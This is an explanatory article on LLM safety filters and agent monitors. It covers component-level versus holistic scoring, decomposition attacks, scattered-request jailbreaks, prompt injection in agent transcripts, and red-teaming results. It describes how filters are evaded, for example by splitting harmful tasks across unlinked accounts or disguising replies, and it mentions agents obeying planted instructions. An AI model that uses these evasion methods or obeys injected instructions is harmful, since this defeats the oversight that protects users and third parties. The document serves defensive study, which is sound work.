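# Judging Parts or the Whole: How LLM Safety Filters Miss Harm in Large and Nested Inputs

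## What safety filters read and how they decide

A safety filter for a large language model (LLM) is a program that reads the model's input, its output, or both, and decides whether to let the text through. LLMs such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude will attempt almost any task described in plain language, and some requests are dangerous or abusive. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests, and many providers also add a separate filter. This filter is often a second language model or a small classifier, usually called a guard model, that labels a prompt, a response or an exchange as safe or unsafe.

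Guard models often receive long inputs, such as contracts, code repositories and conversations that run for days, and instructions can arrive inside lists, tables and code blocks. A filter can check such an input in pieces or as a whole. Checking the pieces separately misses harm that exists only in their combination, while a single check of the whole can miss a small harmful part in a large amount of harmless text. Measurements inside guard models link some of the misses in whole-input checks to attention, the mechanism by which a language model gathers information from the words in its input.

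### One request from end to end

Suppose an employee attaches a sixty-page supplier contract to a company's assistant and asks for a summary of the payment terms. Usually, a prompt filter screens the prompt before it reaches the main model, and a response filter screens the reply before it reaches the employee, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026). Each filter needs its own run of a guard model, so each adds delay and cost. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same order for Model Armor, a screening service that customers can place in front of any LLM.

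The input filter runs first. It receives the employee's question and the contract but may not read them together. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter treats the user's words and third-party documents as separate kinds of input because the attacker differs. A user may try to talk the model out of its rules, while a document may carry hidden instructions the user doesn't know about. If the input filter blocks the input, the application gets an error and the main model never receives the text.

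Otherwise the main model reads the request, usually with more context than any filter has, including the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the contract and the question. The model may then decline the request, but this is a tendency learned in refusal training, not a separate check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested that tendency against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it. Without filters, the system refused 14% of jailbreak attempts held out of the filters' training data. Adding one classifier on the input and another on the output raised this to over 95%. The test covered only jailbreaks about chemical weapons and used models that Anthropic has since replaced, so the 14% does not estimate how often a current model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

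The output filter then reads the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing it. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built scores the reply after every token (a word or fragment of a word) and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. They also ran a red-teaming exercise, paying outsiders to attack the system. During the exercise, a deployment fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one participant's report looked like a general break of the defence until the team found the fault. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores alongside a generated reply, but for a streamed reply those scores arrive only when the full text is ready, after a developer who displays the stream as it comes has already shown all of it.

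Some providers and developers also monitor activity across requests. OpenAI suggests that developers use its flags to send a request to human review or to intervene with accounts that repeatedly submit flagged content. The simplest monitoring relies on a log of earlier verdicts, so it misses harmful requests that passed every filter. More ambitious monitors reread the conversation.

Agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks by calling other software, give safety filters more points to check. Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. A filter may read only part of the content at these points. OpenAI's moderation reads a tool call's arguments and the tool's output when they appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names, descriptions or schemas, which the main model does read.

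### The unit of evaluation

A filter's unit of evaluation is the text it scores in one judgment. The smallest unit in common use is the segment, which is a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens from a longer message. Progressively larger units are the message (one prompt or one reply), the exchange (a prompt and its reply) and the conversation (all the turns so far). For agents, the natural large unit is the plan, the whole series of steps toward a goal, including steps that other agents carry out. A check on a single tool call uses a much smaller unit.

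Providers do not always advertise the unit of text a filter inspects, but that unit limits what the filter can catch. Google Cloud lists as a limitation that Model Armor inspects each prompt and each response independently and keeps no conversation history. If the harm in the contract example appeared only when the employee's first and third questions were read together, Model Armor could not connect them, however accurate its classifiers were.

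### Two decision rules

Write *x* for an input and *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ for the parts into which someone has divided it. Let *f* be a guard model that turns any text into a score between 0 and 1, higher meaning more likely harmful, and let τ be the threshold. Component-level evaluation scores each part by itself and applies the rule

flag if max( *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) ) ≥ τ.

Holistic evaluation scores everything in one judgment:

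flag if *f*(*x*) ≥ τ.

Both rules can use the same guard model, but they give it different text to score, and they can disagree in either direction. Suppose τ = 0.5 and an input has three parts. If the parts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 but the whole scores 0.8, the component rule passes an input that the holistic rule flags. Such an input may carry distributed intent, a harmful purpose that no single part shows. If one part scores 0.9 but the whole scores 0.3, the holistic rule passes an input that the component rule flags. Adding a harmless fourth part cannot lower the maximum score, so padding cannot get a flagged input past the component rule, provided the boundaries between the original parts stay where they were. However, each part the component rule scores is another chance for a false alarm.

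Whether a filter judges a component or the whole depends on what counts as the whole. A filter that reads a full sixty-page prompt in one pass judges the whole prompt but only part of the exchange, because it has not read the reply. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier reads only the reply, so a user who first agreed on a code with the model could receive an answer that looked like nonsense on its own. They therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. Later designs judge the prompt and reply together.

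Their streaming classifier also shows that the rules can mix. It stops the reply if any token's score passes the threshold, which is a maximum, but each score depends on the whole reply up to that token. The rule is therefore a maximum over growing wholes:

flag if max( *f*(first token), *f*(first two tokens), …, *f*(all tokens) ) ≥ τ.

When a filter scores a long reply as it is generated, it scores an early harmful passage before the harmless text that follows exists, but it scores a late one together with all the text before it.

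### How much text the products accept

Which rule a deployment uses often depends on how much text its filter can take. The clearest example is Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small open classifier for prompt attacks, which Curiosity's catalogue entry *Prompt Guard 2* says was released in April 2025. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the classifier has a window of 512 tokens, roughly 2,000 characters of English. Meta recommends the component rule for longer prompts, advising developers to split them into segments and scan the segments in parallel. Our sixty-page contract would become dozens of segments, and the classifier would judge each one separately.

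Microsoft's limits are larger, but developers still have to split long texts. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a page that appears to date from 2024, gives a default maximum of 10,000 characters for text analysis and recommends splitting longer texts as needed. For Prompt Shields, it allows a prompt of 10,000 characters plus up to five documents totaling another 10,000. An older preview page, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, states that anything longer produces an error. Other companies have built the splitting into their own software. According to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, AISIX, a gateway between applications and the AI services they use, cuts text into chunks of at most 10,000 characters and sends each chunk to Azure in a separate call. The calls run one after another with no cap on their number, so the waiting time grows in proportion to the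 length of the text.

Google has instead enlarged the window. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters on May 28, 2025, then 10,000 for the prompt-injection and jailbreak filter on July 28, 2025. On August 25, 2026, the limit for that filter, and for the filters on general harmful content and child sexual abuse material, rose to 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters), roughly 33 times the original limit. The contract now fits in one reading, but the filter might still miss one bad clause in it, because the limit determines only how much text the service will process, not how accurate the filter is at that length.

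How a service handles text over its limit matters as much as the limit itself. An error is hard to overlook, but according to older Google Cloud documentation, detection became less accurate beyond the limit and the service returned no error. Google Cloud now says that a filter that finds nothing in an over-long input returns a code meaning that it skipped execution, which is distinct from the code for "no match". An application that checks only for a match and lets everything else pass will still treat an unfinished scan as a clean one. The company sets no token limit for text that it screens as a real-time stream.

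The other two large providers offer less guidance. OpenAI's moderation guide limits image files to 20 MB but gives no limit for text and no advice on splitting it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) covers throughput, the amount of text a customer may send per second, not the length of a single input.

### How a guard model reaches a score

Most current guard models are transformers, the same kind of neural network as the LLMs they protect. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In every layer several units called attention heads move information between tokens. Within one head, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all computed from its current list of numbers. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token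 it may draw on, and each comparison yields a raw score *s*; the better the match, the higher the score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / ( exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) ).

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and passes on the sum. Different heads match on different features, and later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so a weight in a late layer may reflect information from other tokens as well as the original word.

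In a generative language model a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token is therefore the only one with access to the entire input, and a guard model of this type gives its verdict there. The input classifier of Sharma and colleagues works in this way: a template that describes the task surrounds the whole input, and the model answers by predicting the next token. The final layer assigns one raw score to "unsafe" and another to "safe", and the gap between the two, the verdict's logit margin, determines *f*(*x*). Khatri and colleagues do without a guard model and train a small classifier on the main model's own internal state, but they too take that state from the last token. Whatever the contract contains has to reach this one position, through heads whose weights sum to 1 no matter how many pages there are. (Prompt Guard 2 belongs to an older family, BERT,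 in which tokens can draw on text in both directions, but its weights obey the same sum.)

### Measuring a filter

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs through a filter, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 27 | 873 | 900 |

Unsafe recall is the fraction of harmful inputs that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags, here 27 out of 900, or 0.03. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so even a 3 per cent false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 80 of them and wrongly stop about 3,000 harmless ones. This is why Sharma and colleagues tested their later classifiers on production traffic,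 where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Changing a filter's threshold trades recall against the false-positive rate. Google Cloud lets customers choose among three confidence levels for Model Armor. It describes the risk of false positives as very low at the level that requires the most confidence and high at the most sensitive level, which it does not recommend for general content. A claim about recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* claims that version 4 of its prompt-attack filter has higher recall on conversational inputs and a lower false-positive rate, but it gives no numbers.

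AUC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate) measures a filter's performance without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that the filter scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it can hide a failure that matters in practice. If extra text lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but recall at the old threshold could fall sharply.

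Providers sometimes report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is a different measure from AUC. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are harmful. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. On this measure, random guessing would score the share of harmful inputs in the test set, rather than the 0.5 it would score on AUC. The tests date from September 2024. The outside datasets that OpenAI names consist of tweets, forum posts and online comments, so developers can infer little from the results about how the same model would do on a sixty-page contract.

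## How harmless parts add up to a harmful request

Component-level evaluation checks each part of an input separately, so it passes any input whose parts all look harmless. Better training can fix the misses caused by weak classifiers. But even a classifier that labels every part correctly will miss a request that is harmful only when its parts are combined.

### A definition of distributed intent

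Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the problem for LLM agents. A user with a harmful goal *h* sends the sub-requests *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ. Writing ⊨ for "is enough to accomplish", they require that

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every single *i*.

Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests that together accomplish the goal, though none does so alone. The harmful tasks in their benchmark have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. An input has distributed intent if its parts meet the same two conditions, whether those parts are messages, paragraphs of one prompt or an agent's tool calls. A long, otherwise harmless document with one openly harmful paragraph does not qualify, because that paragraph is harmful by itself.

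The definition concerns what the parts can accomplish, so a request that falls well short of the goal can still look suspicious to a filter. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a narrower class of tasks, which the service refuses when asked directly but which can be split into smaller requests that it should allow when it sees each one alone. The attacker must also need the service's answers, since otherwise blocking them would not prevent the harm.

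Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack in which the operators split their work into tasks for Claude that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

### Three facts that identify a person

Privacy provides a harmless example. A clinic removes the names from its patient records and lets staff question an assistant about them. An output filter should stop any reply that would identify a patient. Assume an invented country of 60 million people, with 3,000 postcodes of 20,000 residents each, equal numbers of men and women, and birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. A guard model might give these scores:

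| Text the filter scores | People who match | Score | Verdict at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 20,000 | 0.10 | Pass |
| Birth date | about 2,050 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Sex | 30,000,000 | 0.05 | Pass |
| All three, about one patient | usually one | 0.90 | Flag |

The highest part score is 0.20, so the component rule passes the reply that the holistic rule flags. The low part scores are correct, because thousands of people share each fact. But each postcode has 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex and only 20,000 residents, so about 71% of residents share their combination with nobody else in the postcode. Anyone with a register of names, addresses and birth dates could identify them. Postcode and birth date alone still single out about 50% of residents, which fits the definition because it requires only that no single fact causes the harm by itself.

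Adding the scores instead of taking the maximum would not help. The scores for the three facts sum to 0.35. A reply that gave one patient's postcode, a second patient's birth date and a third patient's sex would also score 0.35, but it would identify nobody. The first reply is harmful because its three facts describe the same person. Scores for the separate facts don't capture that connection, so no threshold on their sum can separate the two replies.

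### The limit on part-level rules

The clinic's problem is general. Let *g* be any rule that looks at one part and either flags or passes it, such as a guard model with a threshold, a list of banned words, or a human reviewer who sees one part at a time. The filter flags an input if *g* flags at least one of its parts. Suppose a harmful combination *x* has parts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and each part also occurs in some harmless input that must pass.

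1. The harmless input that contains *x*₁ must pass, so *g* has to pass every part of it, including *x*₁.
2. The same reasoning applies to *x*₂ and to every other part of *x*.
3. Since *g* passes all the parts of *x*, the filter passes *x*.

This argument holds however accurate *g* is. The clinic's filter must allow postcodes when staff plan a new branch, birth dates when they schedule vaccinations and patients' sex when they compile statistics, so it must also allow the three together. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion about requests to a commercial LLM service. Ordinary users there ask for the same pieces as an attacker, so classifying the current request more accurately cannot distinguish them from the attacker.

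A part-level filter can catch the combination only if it stops some harmless inputs as well. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of harmless inputs that contain *x*ᵢ. To catch *x*, the filter must flag at least one part, and the cheapest choice is the rarest one, so

false-positive rate ≥ min( *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ ).

To catch the combination for every possible patient, the clinic's filter would have to flag all postcodes, all birth dates or all mentions of sex. If these appear in 8%, 3% and 10% of harmless replies, the filter will wrongly stop at least 3% of harmless replies, or 3,000 in every 100,000. Training can help the filter find the part that appears least often in harmless replies, but it cannot bring the false-positive rate below 3%.

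Blocking parts at random does no better. Sun and colleagues allow a defence to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces as an attack. If a filter cannot tell harmless requests from an attacker's and refuses each with a probability of 1%, all the parts of a seven-part task get through with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93%, and the user can retry any part that is blocked.

The proof assumes that the harmful and harmless inputs contain exactly the same part. In practice, an attacker may word a request unusually, and a classifier can learn to recognise that wording. Sun and colleagues removed this clue from their benchmark by collecting many harmless requests for each piece and rotating which request supplied the attacker's answer. Real attackers may be less careful, so a part-level filter could do better than the proof suggests. But a provider can't count on this, because an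 attacker can copy the wording of ordinary requests.

A filter that reads the parts together can avoid the limit of judging them separately. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) attributes the difficulty that input and output detectors have with split tasks to the lack of context from the other parts. But the filter must also be able to tell that the parts belong together. If an attacker sends them from accounts that the service cannot link and combines the answers elsewhere, the service's records may look exactly as they would if unconnected people had asked. Sun and colleagues prove that no rule based on those records alone can tell the two situations apart, even if it uses the complete history of requests. Wider monitoring can still catch some distributed misuse, although *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) concludes that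 it does not solve the problem.

### Censorship as a security problem

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early general account of why filters fail against combinations. They model a filter as a test of whether a string belongs to a permitted set *P*. A string outside *P* gets replaced, for example by a refusal. They then write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*( *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ ),

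where each *e*ᵢ is a permitted expression and *S* is the structure that joins them. In the clinic's case the expressions are the three facts, and the structure is the knowledge that they describe one patient. The filter can ensure that every string it releases belongs to *P*, but this says nothing about what a user can build from several such strings. Nor can the provider solve the problem by banning the pieces, because a useful model must be able to produce words and letters, and every forbidden text consists of those. The argument holds whether the filter judges meaning or only matches fixed patterns.

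The paper also contains two results about harm hidden in a single text. The first relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. The second concerns models that can reversibly encode their output in any way a user asks. If the filter does not know which codes the user can read, any output might be an encoded forbidden text, so the provider has to permit everything or nothing. The input classifier of Sharma and colleagues partly addresses this by blocking attempts to set up a code. Neither result depends on splitting a task, so both are separate from distributed intent.

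The argument about combinations depends on a capable user, one who knows the structure *S* and which permitted questions will yield the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that prints letters of the alphabet, which reveals no secrets because anyone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficult work lies in the pieces rather than in joining them, which they recommend assessing case by case. They don't estimate how often real tasks divide in a way that helps an attacker.

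The paper also assumes that the user can request each piece in a separate context, where the filter has access to neither the other pieces nor the structure. Its claim that defence is futile in most cases depends on this assumption and would be too strong for a filter that receives all the pieces in one prompt. Glukhov and colleagues did not study methods that read a model's internal representations, or "global" filters, which combine several sources such as the input and the output, although they expected global filters to remain vulnerable to split requests. They recommended borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security. They also considered restricting users to approved prompt templates so that the provider could check every combination in advance, but there could be too many combinations to check, and the model would become little more than a lookup table.

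### Safety as a limit on leaked information

Two years later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, replaced the yes-or-no test of each output with a measure of how much a user learns. Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer, and a user gives it probability *p* before talking to the model and *p*′ afterwards. The leak is

*p*′ × log( *p*′ / *p* ).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, since the user still thinks the answer is very unlikely.

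The clinic example shows why this measure suits distributed intent. If the forbidden question is whose record it is, a stranger starts by giving the right person a probability of 1 in 60 million. The birth date alone raises this to about 1 in 2,050, a leak of 0.005, and the postcode or sex alone leaks less. All three facts together can raise it to certainty, a leak of 17.9. For someone who already knows the postcode and sex, which leave 10,000 candidates, the birth date alone can identify the person, a leak of 9.2. How much a fact leaks therefore depends on what the reader already knows, which a filter cannot determine from the fact alone.

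Glukhov and colleagues address this by requiring a safe mechanism to limit the worst-case expected leak across a chosen set of starting beliefs and every possible set of *k* questions. Checking all those sets directly is impractical, so they prove a bound based on single interactions. If no interaction can leak more than ε, the total over *k* interactions is at most *k*ε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, a provider using this bound to guarantee a total leak of no more than 1 over 100 questions would have to limit the leak from each answer to 0.01.

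They propose doing this by randomising some of the model's responses, an idea they connect to the history of data privacy. Early attempts to anonymise data removed names and other direct identifiers, but this failed because the remaining data could be combined with other information to identify people. Differential privacy, a later method, adds controlled noise to data or answers so that no single person's data has much influence on the result.

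Such protection also limits harmless users. A second theorem in the paper caps what they can learn from an answer at ε plus an allowance for information that the forbidden knowledge does not determine. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses of a medicine wants much the same facts as a poisoner, so a strict limit on the poisoner also restricts the nurse. Someone asking about medieval poetry would be largely unaffected. The theorem gives only an upper limit on usefulness, so a provider can't use it to calculate how much less useful a particular filter would make the answers.

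The guarantee also requires a provider to specify the forbidden questions and their answers, describe what attackers might already know, and limit how many questions each attacker can ask. Providers rarely have the information to do this, and a person with many unlinked accounts can get around the question limit. The theory measures both usefulness and harm only as information gained. This measure fits a factual question better than a request to edit a letter, and it misses the damage an agent can do without teaching its user anything, such as by sending a payment or deleting a file. Even where the theory rules out a perfect filter, a provider may find an acceptable one if it wants to stop most attacks and doesn't need a guarantee against the worst one.

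### When one part is enough

A filter can recognise many harmful requests without the rest of the conversation because they state their purpose openly. Checking each part separately is enough if every harmful input contains at least one part that the filter recognises and that no harmless input needs. An instruction hidden in the supplier contract that tells the assistant to forward confidential files would usually be such a part. Sun and colleagues accept that a filter that sees only the current request is enough in principle when an attacker asks directly for something harmful.

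A filter can still catch a split task if one of its parts is rare. Suppose six of seven parts are common, but the seventh occurs in only 1 in 10,000 harmless inputs. A filter that flags the seventh part would raise about ten false alarms per 100,000 harmless inputs. The attacker therefore needs every part to be common, which may be difficult for a specialised task.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, provide some evidence on how well models recognise harm within a single prompt. They sorted defences into four "checkpoints" by whether they check the input or the output, and whether they look for literal content or intent. They rewrote 81 harmful requests with techniques aimed at each checkpoint and ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each response from 0% for a full refusal to 100% for full compliance.

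The average score was about 12% for the original requests and 13% when the rewriting targeted literal checks on the input. It rose to 60% when the rewriting changed the request's apparent purpose, and to 72–79% when it targeted the output checks. The models were good at refusing openly harmful requests, as the objection predicts, but much worse once a user made the request's purpose look respectable.

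The contrast between input and output checks is less certain because the prompts aimed at output checks also disguised their purpose, so their scores combine both effects. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction and do not claim that the models contain four separate filters. They tested only single prompts, so the results do not measure distributed intent. They also included no harmless requests, so the results do not show how many false alarms a stricter model would raise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, for which the percentages may not hold.

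Whether a single request reveals intent also depends on its subject. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) examines harmful requests worded like legitimate ones. In its user study, 72.6% of responses favoured refusing the request related to pornography and 66.3% the one related to bomb making, but only 12.6% favoured refusing the one related to gaslighting. A filter that read only the query blocked many of the attack requests in the paper's tests. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests it would also block, though the limit on part-level rules implies that it would block some. If a harmful user and a harmless user send identical text, no filter can distinguish them using only that text, but the model may still be able to give both a general explanation without actionable details.

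## Filters and monitors that judge the whole exchange

A filter cannot connect pieces of a request that it never reads together, so the most direct fix is to let it read more. Anthropic has replaced separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply with one that reads both. For agents, whose harmful tasks can stretch over dozens of messages, researchers at the University of Oxford have compared monitors that read one message with those that read the whole history. Reading more text at once caught more harm in both cases, but in the Oxford tests, whole-history monitors did little better than chance on one kind of attack when they were instructed to check for the wrong thing.

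### One classifier for prompt and reply

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers of Sharma and colleagues. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking prompt and left the main model to put it together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals.

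A scattered request is a form of distributed intent. The input classifier read all the pieces in one pass but missed the request because they were still separate, and the main model joined them only in its reply. A filter that reads the parts together must also work out how they fit. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable after the input classifier had finished, once the model began to answer, because the reply restored the fragments in forms that resembled the codes the classifier had learned to block.

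The new exchange classifier keeps reading. It scores the prompt alone, and then, as the main model writes, it scores the prompt together with the reply so far, after each batch of tokens. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₘ for the growing reply. The old pair flagged an exchange if

*f*ᵢₙ(*x*) ≥ τᵢₙ or max( *f*ₒᵤₜ(*y*₁), …, *f*ₒᵤₜ(*y*ₘ) ) ≥ τₒᵤₜ,

and the exchange classifier flags it if

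max( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*, *y*₁), …, *f*(*x*, *y*ₘ) ) ≥ τ.

No score in the old rule depends on both the prompt and the reply. Rereading everything from the start of the prompt for every batch of tokens would take a lot of computation, so the classifier stores its calculations for text it has already read and processes only the new tokens.

The change needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took their standard input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the reply as well. The new classifier uses about 50% more compute than the old pair because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

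### The red-teaming results

Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers set the thresholds so that both systems would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

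| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

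Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarises the result as cutting successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. More exactly, red-teamers found serious attacks about half as often per query.

The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and the 15 vulnerabilities fell between them at random in proportion to the number of queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. A later Anthropic system, which also judges the exchange but first runs checks that use less compute, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. This is almost the same rate as the exchange classifier's, which gives the result some support, although the later test replaced four of the eight questions and used newer classifiers.

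The two systems also differed in more than what the classifier could see. They protected different models, which may differ in how readily they refuse or how well they follow a complicated attack. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect, because earlier tests found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The size of the classifier, which they do not discuss as a difference, seems more important. The old system used a smaller model to judge replies, and the new one used a Haiku-sized model, so some of the improvement could come from a more capable classifier rather than from access to the prompts. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to give the same classifier the same replies with and without their prompts. Stricter refusal is a less likely explanation, since refusals on production traffic fell.

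Attacks of this kind also make the main model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that each scatter the request and disguise the reply. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Because both attacks combined the two techniques, these figures do not show how much scattering alone lowers accuracy.

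A provider can't rely on this loss as a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests attackers can find methods with a smaller loss. The title of a later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), states that the strongest models avoid the loss.

### A benchmark for monitoring agents

An agent may carry out a harmful task over many requests, and no single exchange may contain all of it. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark in Oxford that tests how well monitors follow such tasks. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, including user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results.

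The transcripts cover two threats, decomposed harmful tasks and prompt injection. In 1,164 transcripts, a user leads the agent through a harmful task split into steps, and in half of these the user also mixes in unrelated harmless requests. Another 583 show ordinary tasks with several steps. In 2,828, an outsider plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947. The remaining 1,644 begin like the decomposed tasks but end when the agent refuses to continue.

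The user requests and the openings of the injection transcripts come from older datasets. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the rest, including invented results for every tool call. This is the benchmark's main weakness, because a monitor might respond to patterns in Gemma's writing that real agents do not share. Gemma was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the decomposed tasks, which could have made the agent's messages more revealing than they would be in practice. Pramod and colleagues tested this by regenerating 50 harmful transcripts without giving Gemma the goal. One monitor's AUC over the first eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. Clues from the harmful goal therefore probably don't explain the monitor's performance, but other clues in Gemma's writing may.

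Each monitor is a language model with instructions to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolds. The transcript counts as flagged if any rating reaches the threshold, so the rule is again a maximum over many judgments, and the monitors differ in what goes into each one:

- The one-message monitor reads the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The content monitor reads everything so far and rates the intent behind the tasks taken together.
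- The action monitor also reads everything so far, but rates only the agent's current action.
- The extract-and-evaluate monitor works in two steps. An extractor reads everything so far and copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. An evaluator then rates those passages, having read nothing else except the user's first message.

With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the results were as follows. Recall is the highest value at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

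| Monitor | AUC, decomposed tasks | Recall, decomposed tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.921 |
| Content | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.521 |
| Action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.990 |

### What the earlier messages add

On decomposed tasks, the one-message monitor missed about 22% of the harmful transcripts and the content monitor missed about 4%. These monitors differ in both the question they answer and the amount of text they read, so the action monitor is a better comparison. It answers the same question as the one-message monitor, at the same points in the transcript, but with the history available. It missed about 6%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the history.

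On all nine models where Pramod and colleagues ran both monitors, the content monitor had a higher AUC than the one-message monitor, by 0.033 to 0.089. The size of the gain in recall is less certain. When they resampled the transcripts to estimate the uncertainty, 12% of the samples had no threshold at which the one-message monitor met the 10% limit.

The limit on part-level rules applies when every part also occurs in harmless inputs. Many of these tasks include a step that does not, such as logging in to a company's systems with stolen passwords, which helps explain how a monitor that never reads two messages together reached an AUC of 0.904. A language model that labelled the transcripts found at least one action that was harmful by itself in 1,059 of the 1,164 decomposed tasks. Pramod and colleagues left the other 105 out of the recall figures. Those 105 are the closest to pure distributed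 intent, so the benchmark probably understates how much a monitor needs the history when every step looks ordinary.

A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for most services. Anthropic set its exchange classifier to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because most of their monitors could meet it. At 2%, five of the six combinations of threat and monitor (one-message, content or action) had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest rating. The recall figures are therefore useful for comparing monitors, but they don't show that any of them is ready to block real traffic.

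### Harmful content and harmful action

The content monitor had the highest AUC of the four on decomposed tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.521 on prompt injection, close to random scoring. This happened because the harmless transcripts also contain malicious instructions. Suppose two agents read the sixty-page supplier contract, in which a planted sentence tells them to forward confidential files. One forwards the files, and the other ignores the sentence and writes the summary. Both transcripts contain the planted sentence, so a monitor that rates the content may give both a high score. The content monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the transcripts in which the agent had ignored the instruction, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%.

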